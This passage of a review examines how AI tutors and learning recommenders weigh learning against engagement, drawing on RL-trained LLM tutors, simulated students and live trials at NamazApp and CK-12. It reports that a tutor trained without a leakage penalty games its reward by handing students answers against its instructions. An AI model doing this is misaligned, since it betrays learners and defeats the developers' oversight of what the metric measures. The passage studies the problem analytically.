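| Original | 60% | 50% | 58.0% |
| Lessons move on sooner | 66% | 35% | 59.8% |
| More practice before moving on | 56% | 58% | 56.4% |

The version with more practice helps slower learners stay but bores some of the faster ones, and average retention falls by 1.6 points.

The version that moves on sooner raises average retention by 1.8 points but lowers retention among slower learners by 15 points. A dashboard that shows only the average would make this look like a success. The company needs to see results for each group separately before it can discuss how to weight them.

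None of these studies measured how fairness affects retention. Re-ranking lowered Marras and colleagues' measure of accuracy, but less accurate predictions do not necessarily mean that fewer learners return. Doroudi and Brunskill's rule of five correct answers would add practice for everyone, which might bore real learners. It would also increase the number of completed exercises, so a company that measured engagement by that number might consider the fairer rule good for business even if more people eventually quit.

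Fairness could also improve retention. Doroudi and Brunskill warn that small gaps may grow when later lessons build on earlier ones. If the tutor moves a learner on too soon, she may find the next topic impossible and leave. In that case, more practice on the earlier topic would serve both her and the platform.

Live experiments are of limited help in deciding between these possibilities. Heavy users of the reading app Freadom gained more from personalisation than light users did, and the evidence for personalised hints at CK-12, another learning platform, is weak.

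The company could avoid boring faster learners by giving extra practice only to those who need it. Doroudi and Brunskill's separate models do this in simulation, but a real tutor has to identify slower learners from their first few answers. The company's reported results also have to include learners who leave early, as most of Santa's users did. If slower learners are more likely to leave, comparing skill among only the remaining users will make the app look fairer than it is.

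## Simulated students: language-model tutors trained on weighted rewards

When Jiwoo asks an AI assistant a grammar question, it can give her the answer or help her work it out. Giving the answer is quicker, but helping her work it out probably teaches her more. Developers can train a language model to do this by rewarding it for good teaching as well as for correct answers. The training takes thousands of practice conversations, so developers usually use a simulated student, which is another language model.

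### The training loop

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a mathematics tutor. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the student. They chose problems with a single numerical answer that the student could solve alone in 1 to 60 per cent of attempts. Training repeats four steps:

1. The tutor and the student hold eight separate conversations about the same problem, each with at most 16 turns.
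2. After each conversation, the student writes eight solutions. The share with the right answer is the solve rate.
3. A third model judges the conversation. It checks whether the tutor gave away too much too early, and whether the tutor's messages were short, respectful and natural. It makes each check twice, and all four verdicts must be favourable.
4. The software combines the solve rate and the verdicts into one reward. It then adjusts the tutor so that replies from the conversations with the highest rewards become more likely.

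A training run used about 2,000 problems, or 16,000 conversations, and took two days and about $400. The student model never changes, so it does better after a conversation only because its input includes that conversation when it writes its solutions.

### One weight on good teaching

The reward has two goals and one explicit weight, λ:

reward = solve rate, if every verdict is favourable

reward = solve rate − λ, if any verdict is unfavourable

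Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student gets four of eight solutions right after a conversation in which the tutor only asks questions. The reward is 0.5. If the tutor states the answer, which researchers call solution leakage, the student gets seven right but the judge rejects the conversation, so the reward is 0.875 − λ. Leakage therefore produces a higher reward than questioning when λ is 0.25 (0.625), but a lower one when λ is 0.5 (0.375). The weight λ sets how much the immediate solve rate must rise before bad teaching increases the reward. If λ is above 1, no rise is large enough, because the solve rate cannot exceed 1.

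Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor at each of six weights and tested it on 500 new problems. A model from a different family judged whether the tutor had leaked the solution, and another model scored the teaching quality.

| Weight (λ) | Rise in solve rate, in points | Conversations with a leaked solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
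| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

Training with no penalty tripled the rate at which the tutor leaked the answer, although it had instructions never to do so. This version had the highest solve rate of the six, so a team that tracked only that measure would have chosen it.

Most of the leaks could be prevented with little loss in solve rate. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 lowered the solve rate by 5.3 points and leaks by 64.4 points, a loss of about 0.08 points of solve rate for each point of leaks prevented. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.5 lowered the solve rate by about 0.8 points for each point of leaks prevented, ten times as much, which a designer who saw only the two ends of the range would miss.

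A larger weight did not reliably reduce leaks, however. The tutor trained at 1.0 leaked more often than the one trained at 0.75 and had a slightly lower solve rate and a lower teaching score. The tutor trained at 1.25 also beat it on all three measures. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe their tutors as lying on the Pareto front, but their results show that this one does not. Neither does the tutor trained with no penalty, because DeepSeek V3, a much larger model with no special training, achieved a bigger rise in solve rate (39.3 points) with far fewer leaks (46.6 per cent).

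Chance may explain the irregular pattern. The paper gives one result for each weight, without error bars, and warns that this kind of training can be unstable. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary.

The training method, GRPO, may also weaken the effect of λ, because it rescales each reward relative to the group's average and spread. Suppose a group of eight conversations contains four copies of the guided one above and four of the leaking one. With λ at 0.5 the rewards are 0.5 and 0.375, and with λ at 1.5 they are 0.5 and −0.625. Both pairs are rescaled to +1 and −1, so tripling λ has no effect on training. In practice, solve rates vary within each kind of conversation, so λ does have some effect, though increasing it matters less as λ grows.

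If the judge rejects all eight conversations, the penalty cancels out and the tutor learns from the solve rate alone. The conversation with the highest solve rate may well be the one in which the tutor gave away the most.

### Good teaching as a precondition

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version, in which a rejected conversation receives a reward of −λ whatever the solve rate, so the tutor no longer gains from a correct answer it obtained by leaking.

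With λ at 1, the hard version leaked in 5.3 per cent of conversations and raised the solve rate by 12.6 points. The ordinary version at 1.5 leaked almost exactly as often but raised the solve rate by 21.2 points, so the precondition gave no extra protection against leaks and a much smaller gain in the solve rate. When the tutor could write a private plan before each reply, the hard version raised the solve rate by 20.5 points and leaked in 6.9 per cent of conversations. These are also single runs, and they do not show that preconditions are generally worse than weights.

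A tutor can also avoid leaks by not helping much, so the reward needs both goals. When the researchers removed the solve rate from the reward, leaks fell to 3.4 per cent, but the gain in solve rate shrank to 7.6 points. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's specialised tutoring model, leaked in 0.9 per cent of conversations but raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points.

Neither check tests whether the tutor's mathematics is right. In one problem, a student presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the square key and gets 9, so the original number was 81 and the right answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. As an example of good guidance, the paper prints a conversation in which the tutor trained at a weight of 0.75 leads the student to 81 and congratulates him on solving the problem. The paper presents DeepSeek V3's conversation about the same problem as a bad example because the model solved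 everything itself, although it reached the correct answer of 6,561.

The solve rate should discourage such errors, since a student who believes the wrong answer will fail the test. But the tutor can solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it will sometimes teach a mistake even when it follows every rule of good teaching.

### Eight teaching goals

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the single verdict with scores for eight goals, including accuracy. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger open model, first on example dialogues and then with reinforcement learning. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a Google model not used in the training, scored the results out of 100.

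| Goal | What a good tutor does | Original model | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gets the mathematics and the feedback right | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| Leakage control | Lets the student try before giving key steps | 41.1 | 76.5 |
| Completeness | Covers every step and reaches a conclusion | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| Cognitive load | Keeps messages short and clear | 72.3 | 86.9 |
| Guidance | Asks questions that leave the work to the student | 73.1 | 77.3 |
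| Metacognition | Gets the student to explain and check | 37.0 | 82.6 |
| Adaptivity | Changes approach when the student is stuck | 60.9 | 73.5 |
| Emotional support | Encourages, and treats mistakes as normal | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Average | | 69.1 | 84.2 |

During training, a judge model scores each conversation on every goal, and the software rounds each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. It normalises the scores on each goal separately within the group of eight conversations, then averages the eight results with equal weights.

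This stops the goals with the most variable scores from dominating, as readability did in Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments. When Chang and colleagues switched to this method from a single combined reward, their own judge's score for leakage control rose from 74.1 to 84.7, while accuracy fell from 87.3 to 86.6.

The weights are equal by default, but the formula allows others, including weights that change with the student's state. Under the default, mathematical accuracy counts for one eighth of the total, the same as emotional support. Completeness is also a precondition, because an unfinished conversation scores zero on every goal.

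Experienced teachers also compared PEARL's conversations with those of other models, without knowing which was which.

| Compared with | Teachers preferred PEARL | Tie | Teachers preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnoSpark-plus-72B, an open tutoring model | 81.5% | 3.7% | 14.9% |
| MuduoLLM-14B, an open tutoring model | 77.7% | 3.6% | 18.7% |
| The original Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.1% | 4.7% | 31.2% |
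| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 9.2% | 52.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 38.1% | 6.1% | 55.8% |

The teachers' preferences are the best evidence that the training improved the teaching, because the automatic scores depend on the judge. PEARL averages 92.9 to GPT-5.1's 91.8 when scored by the judge that supplied its training rewards, but 84.2 to 85.7 when scored by Gemini-3.1-Pro. A model trained on one judge's rewards can be expected to do better with that judge than with others. Gemini-3.1-Pro is not fully independent either, because an earlier Gemini model labelled the data used to train the first judge.

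### Shorter conversations

PEARL's reward penalises longer conversations, which a platform that earns money from time in its app would want. The penalty applies to the part of a score above the bottom of its level. A score of 0.7, for example, is in the level from 0.6 to 0.8, so the penalty applies to the 0.1 above 0.6. Each turn beyond the shortest finished conversation in the group removes 2 per cent of what remains of that 0.1. Ten extra turns lower the score from 0.7 to about 0.68, and no number of turns can take it below 0.6.

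Normalisation can make this tiny weight on brevity large. If all eight conversations reach the same level on a goal, they differ only in length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that into a full-sized difference in reward. The implicit weight on brevity therefore grows as the tutor becomes more consistent.

The effect was substantial. These scores come from PEARL's own judge:

| Version | Rounds per conversation | Average | Accuracy | Guidance | Adaptivity |
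|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.8 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 83.9 |
| All steps except the length penalty | 15.0 | 92.1 | 88.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| With the length penalty | 6.9 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 88.6 | 90.7 |

Without the penalty, rewarding good teaching more than doubled the length of the conversations. A company that measured minutes of use would prefer this version, especially since its average teaching score was only slightly lower than the shorter version's. The shorter version took fewer than half as many rounds but scored lower on guidance and adaptivity, so some of the extra rounds probably helped the student.

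Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward also encourages shorter conversations by adding a bonus of 0.1 if the tutor ends the conversation before the turn limit. The rewards in both papers trade immediate success against the quality of teaching, or one aspect of teaching against another, and neither includes a term for commercial retention. The simulations stop after one problem, so they cannot show whether a student would come back the next day, or whether the tutor that brings students back is also the one that teaches them best.

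### A test without the tutor's words

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' solve rate is a poor measure of skill gain. The student attempts the problem right after discussing it, with the whole conversation still in view, so it can copy the answer if the tutor has stated it. Leaking the answer therefore raises the measure meant to represent learning, and the penalty for leaking has to counteract the rest of the reward. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test would come later and use different problems.

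Two of them helped write a follow-up, *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026). It tests the student on a new problem that needs the same method but has different numbers or a different story. During the test, the student can see its own notes but nothing the tutor said. The gain is the improvement divided by the room for improvement, like the "learning effect" in exercise recommendation. Instead of an adjustable λ, the reward has two preconditions. The tutor must make no mathematical errors and must not hand over the solution, and a conversation that fails either one gets a fixed reward of −0.2.

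They then removed one part at a time from the recipe for their smallest tutor.

| Version | Gain on a new problem | Conversations in which the tutor handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the preconditions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Trained with a test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |

The simulated student gained about as much from a tutor that gave away most solutions as from one that gave away fewer. The new test removed the reward for giving away solutions, but the tutor kept doing it because it did not lower its reward. Macina and colleagues conclude that a reward for learning gain cannot by itself distinguish teaching from giving away answers. The result could also mean that this simulated student is a poor measure of learning, since people who are told an answer and people who work it out would probably not do equally well on the next problem. The experiment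 ran each version only once, so small differences mean little.

Macina and colleagues also retested the earlier tutor. It did slightly better than the untrained model on the problem it had taught (a gain of 0.22 against 0.18) but not on a new one (0.13 against 0.14). The uncertainty ranges overlap in both comparisons. The retest provides no evidence that the 2025 training helped students beyond the problem under discussion.

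The retest also shows how much the leakage figures depend on the definition. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 29.3 per cent of conversations in the 2025 paper and 92.9 per cent in the new one. The newer judge is stricter and counts it as a leak if the tutor names the key method before the student has attempted anything. The tutor's instructions also changed, so the two papers' percentages cannot be compared.

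Even the improved reward covers only one problem, and this affected what the tutor learned. The largest tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before training, but it stopped setting them independent work. Gradually withdrawing help prepares a student to work alone, but the benefit comes over several problems, after the reward has been calculated. Encouragement stayed at about 2 per cent of the tutor's moves because nothing in the reward depended on it.

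### How real the students are

A simulated student can also mislead by behaving unlike a person. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models real conversations between tutors and middle-school pupils and asked them to produce the pupil's next message. When the real pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with instructions adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues made the same one only 2.2 per cent of the time. Models trained on real tutoring conversations matched the pupils' style and behaviour better, but the best of them still reproduced only about 8 per cent of the errors. Simulated students that relied on instructions alone also gave too many correct answers.

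Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a weaker model as the student and gave it harder problems, so it did make many mistakes. Macina and colleagues defend the same choice, arguing that the errors are the model's own rather than imitated, though they accept that it lacks a human learner's working memory and emotions. But a language model's errors need not resemble a child's, so a tutor trained on them may become good at correcting only that model's habitual mistakes.

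PEARL's simulated students are more elaborate. The software tracks which pieces of knowledge each student has mastered and assigns traits such as perseverance and attention. Human experts asked to tell the simulated students' replies from real pupils' were right 61.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Yet the students gave an incorrect answer in only 4.5 per cent of their turns and showed frustration or disengagement in 2.9 per cent. They seemed unsure or confused in 47.6 per cent, so a tutor gets plenty of practice with confusion but little with wrong answers or discouraged pupils. The training also improved results on two other simulators, by an average of 11.0 and 14.9 points, but the students in those simulators were wrong even less often.

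*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to specify what a simulated learner knows and how teaching should change its behaviour, rather than rely on fluent conversation alone. PEARL partly does this by tracking mastery, while the Llama student has no state apart from the conversation. It cannot forget a lesson by the following week, so a tutor gains nothing by making the lesson memorable.

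The choice of simulator can determine whether training helps. In a chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) compared tutors whose rewards came from different simulated students. People rated the tutor trained with a model built specifically to simulate students best on all three measures. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student scored lower for accuracy than one with no reinforcement learning. These ratings of the tutors' advice do not show that anyone's chess improved.

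None of the three papers on mathematics tutors reports a test with human learners. The teachers who evaluated PEARL read conversations with simulated students, so they could judge whether the teaching looked good but not whether a child would have learned from it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task. Even fewer measured what people could do with new problems or after a delay. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend thorough A/B tests with real students before any such tool goes into wide use.

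## Live experiments that measured both goals

Simulated students stay or leave according to rules that researchers wrote, so only an experiment on real learners can show how much use a company gains or loses by teaching differently. That experiment has to measure learning as well as use. Two published experiments measured more than one goal. One compared ways of choosing the next lesson in a religious education app, and the other compared hints on a large science platform.

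### Three ways to choose the next lesson

NamazApp is a mobile app that teaches beginners how to perform the Muslim prayer. Askarbekuly and Luković reviewed educational recommenders in order to build one that measures learning outside formal courses, and they and two colleagues then tried it on NamazApp. They write that, to their knowledge, no earlier recommender had assessed outcomes in that setting.

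The app had no written list of what its learners should achieve, so the team made one. They started from the goal of praying correctly and used the rules of the Hanafi school of Islamic law to divide it into smaller outcomes, such as knowing how to perform ablution (ritual washing) and what invalidates it. A language model then matched each outcome with the quizzes and exercises that test it, and the app's staff corrected the matches.

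For two weeks, the researchers randomly divided some of the app's users into three groups, which saw different recommendations on the main page:

- On the fixed path, everyone got the same sequence of lessons, chosen by the app's staff.
- Collaborative filtering recommended items that learners with similar histories had preferred.
- The knowledge-based method used the map of outcomes to recommend items that teach them.

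| Method | Learners | Sessions per learner | Recommendations clicked | Mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 1,856 | 6.16 | 30.3% | 0.390 |
| Fixed path | 1,963 | 5.63 | 30.3% | 0.464 |
| Knowledge-based | 1,932 | 5.02 | 30.1% | 0.421 |

The fixed path did better than the knowledge-based method on every measure, so the company could drop the knowledge-based method without deciding how much to value a session.

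Choosing between the other two, collaborative filtering and the fixed path, does require deciding how much mastery an extra session is worth. Collaborative filtering brought 0.53 more sessions per learner, but mastery was 0.074 lower, a loss of 0.14 for each extra session. A company that preferred collaborative filtering on these results would be giving one extra session per learner an implicit weight of at least 0.14 of mastery, about 30 per cent of what the average learner on the fixed path achieved.

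Without the mastery column, the decision would have looked easy. Click rates were almost identical, and collaborative filtering had the most sessions.

Dominance here also depends on counting sessions as a benefit. More sessions benefit the platform, but each one takes up the learner's time. If fewer sessions are treated as better, the fixed path and the knowledge-based method both dominate collaborative filtering, since their learners reached higher mastery in fewer sessions. The knowledge-based method returns to the Pareto front because it used the fewest. Its mastery per session was 0.084, compared with 0.082 for the fixed path and 0.063 for collaborative filtering. A busy learner might reasonably choose it, even though the platform would discard it first.

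### How far to trust the mastery gap

The mastery score comes from ordinary use of the app. The software takes the learner's best result for each outcome, from any item that tests it, and adds these results together. A learner who scores 0.4 on the ablution quiz and 0.9 on the ablution exercise gets 0.9 for that outcome.

Askarbekuly and colleagues call this rule deliberately generous. A learner who gets through a quiz by guessing on the fourth attempt receives the same credit as one who knew the answers. But the rule cannot easily explain why collaborative filtering came last, since its learners had more sessions in which to improve their best scores.

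A more serious problem is that outcomes a learner has never been tested on count as zero. The fixed path may take people through quizzes on more outcomes, while collaborative filtering sends them to popular articles or back to familiar topics. If so, part of the gap reflects what the app tested rather than what people learned. Giving everyone the same short quiz after two weeks would have settled the question. The researchers left out separate tests because they wanted to show that an app can measure outcomes during normal use.

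For the same reason, there was no test at the start. The methods can still be compared without one, because random assignment should have spread people who already knew how to pray evenly across the groups. But although the paper describes the scores as learning gains, they measure how well people performed, not how much they improved. They also don't show whether anyone could pray correctly without the app a month later.

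The paper reports averages without margins of error. Askarbekuly and colleagues say the sample was large enough to detect differences in engagement, but they leave establishing statistically significant differences between the methods to a larger, longer experiment. If each learner's mastery lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation cannot be much above 0.5. The gap between the fixed path and collaborative filtering is then at least 4.5 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance.

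However, a sum over many outcomes can exceed 1, and the paper does not state the scale. The mastery gap would no longer be significant if the standard deviation were above about 1.2. Nor would the gap in sessions be significant if the standard deviation were above about 8.4 sessions, which is possible if a few people used the app many times a day. So 0.14 is only a rough estimate of the exchange rate.

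### Choosing hints at CK-12

The second experiment had far more data and an explicit weight. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) studied six middle and high school science courses from CK-12, an American non-profit that offers free courses to schools. Three of the five researchers work for CK-12.

When a student gets a practice question wrong, the software shows her one hint and asks her to try again. The hint might be a short clue, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of keywords, the first letter of the answer, or, in multiple-choice questions, the removal of a wrong option. She completes the practice session when she reaches ten correct answers.

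CK-12's experts had written several hints for most questions but could not easily predict which would work best, so the software began by choosing among them at random. It did this from August 2022 to January 2023 in biology and from January to May 2023 in the other courses, more than 23.8 million times in all, for about a million students. Choosing at random avoided the usual bias of logged data. The software also showed the hints automatically, so the habits of students who ask for hints do not distort the measured effects.

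The researchers then picked the hint with the best average result in the data for each question. This is a simple form of multi-armed bandit, a method for finding the best of several options from the rewards they produce.

### Why 0.4 and 0.6

The designers of the practice system said that their main aims were to increase students' knowledge and their engagement. The logs record neither directly. With the help of experts, Schmucker and colleagues listed seven things that the logs do record and built the reward from two of them:

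reward = 0.4 × correct second attempt + 0.6 × estimated ability

The first term is 1 if the student gets the question right after seeing the hint and 0 otherwise. The researchers included it because helping her with the current question should keep her engaged. The second term is estimated from her first answers to all the questions in the session, adjusted for the questions' difficulty. It favours hints that teach her something she can use on other questions.

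Second-attempt success is an unusual proxy for engagement because it measures correct answers rather than use. Neither term in the reward represents a commercial interest. The study's closest measure of engagement is the share of sessions that students complete, which the researchers tracked but left out of the reward.

The two terms are also on different scales. Second-attempt success runs from 0 to 1, while ability has no fixed limits. Under these weights, a rise of 0.1 in average ability counts as much as a rise of 15 percentage points in second-attempt success.

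One biology question about proteins in cell membranes shows the weights at work. More than 850 students saw each option.

| Help | Correct second attempts | Estimated ability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | −0.167 | 0.025 |
| Clue: the prefix "mono-" means single | 69.3% | 0.195 | 0.394 |
| Clue: "integral" means essential | 25.5% | −0.219 | −0.029 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 77.4% | 0.088 | 0.363 |
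| Definitions of keywords | 25.9% | −0.228 | −0.033 |

The paragraph helped most with the question at hand, while students who saw the clue about the prefix did better over the whole session. The clue has the higher reward at the chosen weights, but the paragraph would have the higher reward if second attempts had more than about 57 per cent of the weight. Each ability estimate has a margin of error of about 0.12, so even at the chosen weights the paragraph may be as good as the clue or better.

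Two of the four hints did slightly worse than no help. Many hints in the biology course did no better than no help, although experts had written all of them.

### The front on 178 questions

In biology, the researchers had enough data to compare the hints for 1,336 questions. The choice of hint had a statistically significant effect on second attempts for 83.2 per cent of these questions, but on ability for only 178 (13.3 per cent). For those 178 questions, they trained a policy at each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and estimated its results on sessions not used for training.

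| Policy | Weight on second attempts | Correct second attempts | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hints | | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Ability only | 0 | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| Combined | 0.4 | 63.7% | 0.332 |
| Second attempts only | 1 | 67.2% | 0.250 |

Across all eleven weights, second-attempt success ranged from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent and ability from 0.250 to 0.332. The researchers and experts together chose a weight of 0.4 because it substantially improved both measures.

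The table supports that choice. The combined policy matched the ability-only policy on ability, and its second-attempt success was 3.1 points higher. Compared with random hints, it achieved the full available gain in ability and about 80 per cent of the available gain in second-attempt success. The policy trained only for second attempts achieved 56 per cent of the gain in ability. Raising the weight on second-attempt success from 0 to 0.4 therefore caused no measurable loss of ability, while raising it from 0.4 to 1 lowered ability by 0.082 and increased second-attempt success by 3.5 points.

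Noise probably explains how a policy can ignore a goal 40 per cent of the time and still match one that pursues only that goal. Ability varies so much between students that the hint with the highest average in the training data is often not the best one. Second-attempt success is easier to measure and tends to rise with ability, so it helps the software choose between hints whose ability scores are close.

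Noise also makes the front uncertain. Each ability figure has a margin of error of about 0.11, which is larger than the front's whole range, though much of that margin may reflect differences between questions, which affect every policy alike. The researchers also selected the 178 questions for having hints with different effects on ability, so these were the questions where a conflict was most likely to appear. At the significance level they used, about 67 of the 1,336 questions would have qualified by chance if no hint had affected ability.

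### Why the weights hardly mattered across the course

The trade-off almost disappeared when Schmucker and colleagues evaluated policies on all 1,336 questions.

| Policy trained for | Correct second attempts | Estimated ability | Completed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random hints) | 55.1% | 0.058 | 82.0% |
| Second attempts | 66.6% | 0.101 | 82.7% |
| Ability | 66.0% | 0.105 | 82.7% |
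| Completed sessions | 66.3% | 0.101 | 82.7% |
| Combined reward | 66.4% | 0.104 | 82.7% |

Changing the objective moved second-attempt success by at most 0.6 points and ability by at most 0.004. Replacing random hints with any of the learned policies changed them far more, by about 11 points and more than 0.04 respectively. Even the policy trained for completion did not lead to more completed sessions than the others.

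One reason is that most questions offer no measurable choice between the goals, and another is the training method. For each question, the software finds the hint with the best combined reward and the hint with the best second-attempt rate. It uses the first only if a statistical test shows that its reward is significantly higher, and otherwise uses the second. The policies for ability and for completion have the same fallback, so all four policies are likely to pick the same hint on many questions.

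The system therefore does not always apply the stated weight of 0.6 on ability. When the data cannot distinguish between two hints, it puts all the weight on second attempts. This is a sensible response to noise, but someone who read only the formula would misjudge how the software chooses hints.

Ability, the slower goal, is harder to pursue because differences between hints are harder to detect. On an average biology question, the researchers found that the best and worst hints differ by 0.230 in second-attempt success, which has a variance of 0.221, and by 0.302 in ability, which has a variance of 3.621. The number of students needed to detect a difference is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference, so ability needs between nine and ten times as many students. Even with hundreds of students per hint, a platform that prioritizes ability may have to choose hints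 mostly by second-attempt success.

### The live test

Schmucker and colleagues then compared the combined policy with randomly chosen hints in live use, in April 2023 for biology and in June and July for the other courses. The test covered about 166,000 practice sessions. Each cell shows the result with random hints, then the result with the combined policy.

| Course | Correct second attempts | Estimated ability | Completed sessions |
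|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% → 68.3% | 0.866 → 1.013 | 67.6% → 71.2% |
| Life science | 55.9% → 64.2% | 0.933 → 1.126 | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| Earth science | 59.3% → 65.8% | 0.566 → 0.718 | 44.1% → 47.6% |
| Physical science | 55.2% → 62.6% | 0.707 → 0.759 | 50.9% → 53.5% |
| Chemistry | 54.7% → 59.2% | 0.991 → 1.075 | 58.1% → 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% → 56.8% | 1.139 → 1.197 | 47.5% → 48.6% |

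The learned hints did better on every measure in every course. Judging by the reported margins of error, chance could explain only three of the eighteen gains: ability in physics, ability in physical science, and completion in physics. Completion rose even though it was not part of the reward, so better help and fuller use of the practice system went together here.

This test cannot show that 0.4 was the right weight, because the researchers did not compare it with other weights live. Such a comparison would need many sessions. In biology, the live gain in ability was about three times the offline estimate, probably because a session can include several hints. If the differences between weights also tripled, the largest difference would be about 0.012, and detecting it reliably would take roughly half a million sessions per policy.

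The measures also stop at the end of the session, so they don't include a delayed test of learning, and most of the questions test recall of facts. The experiment could not have measured retention well either, because it assigned policies to sessions rather than to students. The same student could get learned hints on Monday and random ones on Tuesday. The offline estimates also leave out sessions with fewer than five questions, so they largely miss students who gave up almost at once.

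### Would different students need different hints?

The deployed policy gives everyone the same hint for a given question. Schmucker and colleagues also tested whether it would help to choose hints for each student, using 20 features such as estimated ability, response time and past use of the system. For each of about 7,500 hints, they compared always giving the hint that was best on average with switching to the hint being examined for students whom a model expected to benefit from it.

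Switching significantly improved second attempts for three hints and ability for one. It did not improve the combined reward or completion for any.

The effects of hints varied between students. For 8 per cent of hints, for example, the effect on ability at the end of the session depended on the student's estimated ability when she answered the question. But this variation matters only if it changes which hint is best. If one hint raises success by 20 points among weaker students and 5 among stronger ones, while another raises it by 10 and 2, both groups should get the first hint.

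The researchers found little sign that hints chosen for the average student were wrong for an identifiable group, which is mildly reassuring about the fairness of CK-12's policy. Their tests could have missed small benefits, though, and the researchers suggest that personal differences may matter more for questions that require deeper understanding. They also had no measure of how students regulate their own study or whether students try to game the system.

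### What the platforms had to record

At both platforms, the policy that did best on the quickest measure did worse on the slower one. A team at NamazApp that watched sessions and clicks would have chosen collaborative filtering. On the 178 biology questions, a team at CK-12 that watched only second attempts would have given up nearly half the available gain in ability. However, the conflict at CK-12 was between two of the learner's own goals, so only NamazApp provides direct evidence of a conflict between learning and use.

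Learning can also improve without a detectable change in engagement. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* compared classes whose instructors introduced AI tools at once with classes that waited a term. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the class-level analysis and 0.32 in the student-level analysis. Engagement and satisfaction did not change detectably, and the estimates for both were slightly below zero. A university that relied on activity logs and course evaluations might have dropped tools that were improving learning. The engagement measure was crude, combining attendance in some classes with homework or time online in others, but universities often have only this kind of data.

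The size of a conflict also depends on which options the designers try. At NamazApp, a fixed sequence led to higher mastery than two personalised ones. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same chatbot tutor, but half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while the other half got problems that an algorithm chose to match their progress. Among the 770 students in the analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI.

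Further analysis suggested that the adaptive group learned more because they were more engaged. This explanation is less certain than the exam result, because the researchers randomised the sequence of problems, not engagement. But if it is right, a better sequence improved both engagement and learning.

Collaborative filtering follows the preferences of similar learners, whereas the Taipei algorithm estimates a student's ability and plans the next problems to improve it. The Taipei students also had to solve each problem before moving on, and they were working towards an official certificate. The contrast between the two experiments is therefore stronger evidence about these particular designs than about personalisation in general.

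Askarbekuly and colleagues plan to combine a curated path with adaptive recommendations. If the combination brought more than 6.16 sessions per learner and mastery above 0.464, it would beat all three existing methods on both measures, and the company would no longer have to weigh sessions against mastery. For some questions, none of the hints worked better than giving no help, so Schmucker and colleagues similarly expect CK-12 to gain more from writing better hints than from more complex ways of choosing among the existing ones.

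## Randomised trials and usage logs: does more use mean more learning?

A better hint can help only the students who open the app, and many people with access to learning software barely use it. A company can therefore defend an engagement goal on educational grounds alone.

### The case for engagement goals

Nobody learns from a tool left unopened. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, call consistent use a precondition for AI tutors to deliver on their promise. The argument is strongest where use is lowest. As a rough approximation:

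total gain = hours of use × gain per hour

In one school district studied, children working alone with an AI reading tutor averaged 2.2 minutes a week. The provider says that benefits typically begin at about 30 minutes a week. Reaching that level would multiply use by almost 14, and better teaching is unlikely to multiply the gain per hour by as much. A designer who cared only about learning might therefore sensibly put all her effort into getting children to open the app.

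The formula assumes that the gain per hour stays the same as hours rise. The gain may fall if the extra time goes on easier material, and it can turn negative if the tool replaces better study or does the learner's thinking for her. A trial can test the argument only if it raises use substantially and then measures what learners can do unaided.

### Freadom: more reading, no reading test

Freadom is a phone app that teaches English reading to Indian children aged 3 to 12 through short illustrated stories, usually followed by a quiz. Its maker, Stones2Milestones, assumes that the more stories children read, the closer they get to their educational goals.

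Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, ran a two-week randomised trial on the app. In one section of the app, the treatment group saw stories picked by collaborative filtering, the method NamazApp also tried. The control group kept the stories that human editors had chosen for each grade. The table gives the increases over the control group, with standard errors in brackets.

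| Measure | Personalised section | Whole app |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement score | 60% (17) | 14% (7) |
| Stories completed | 78% (26) | 19% (8) |
| Time spent | 87% (25) | 20% (9) |

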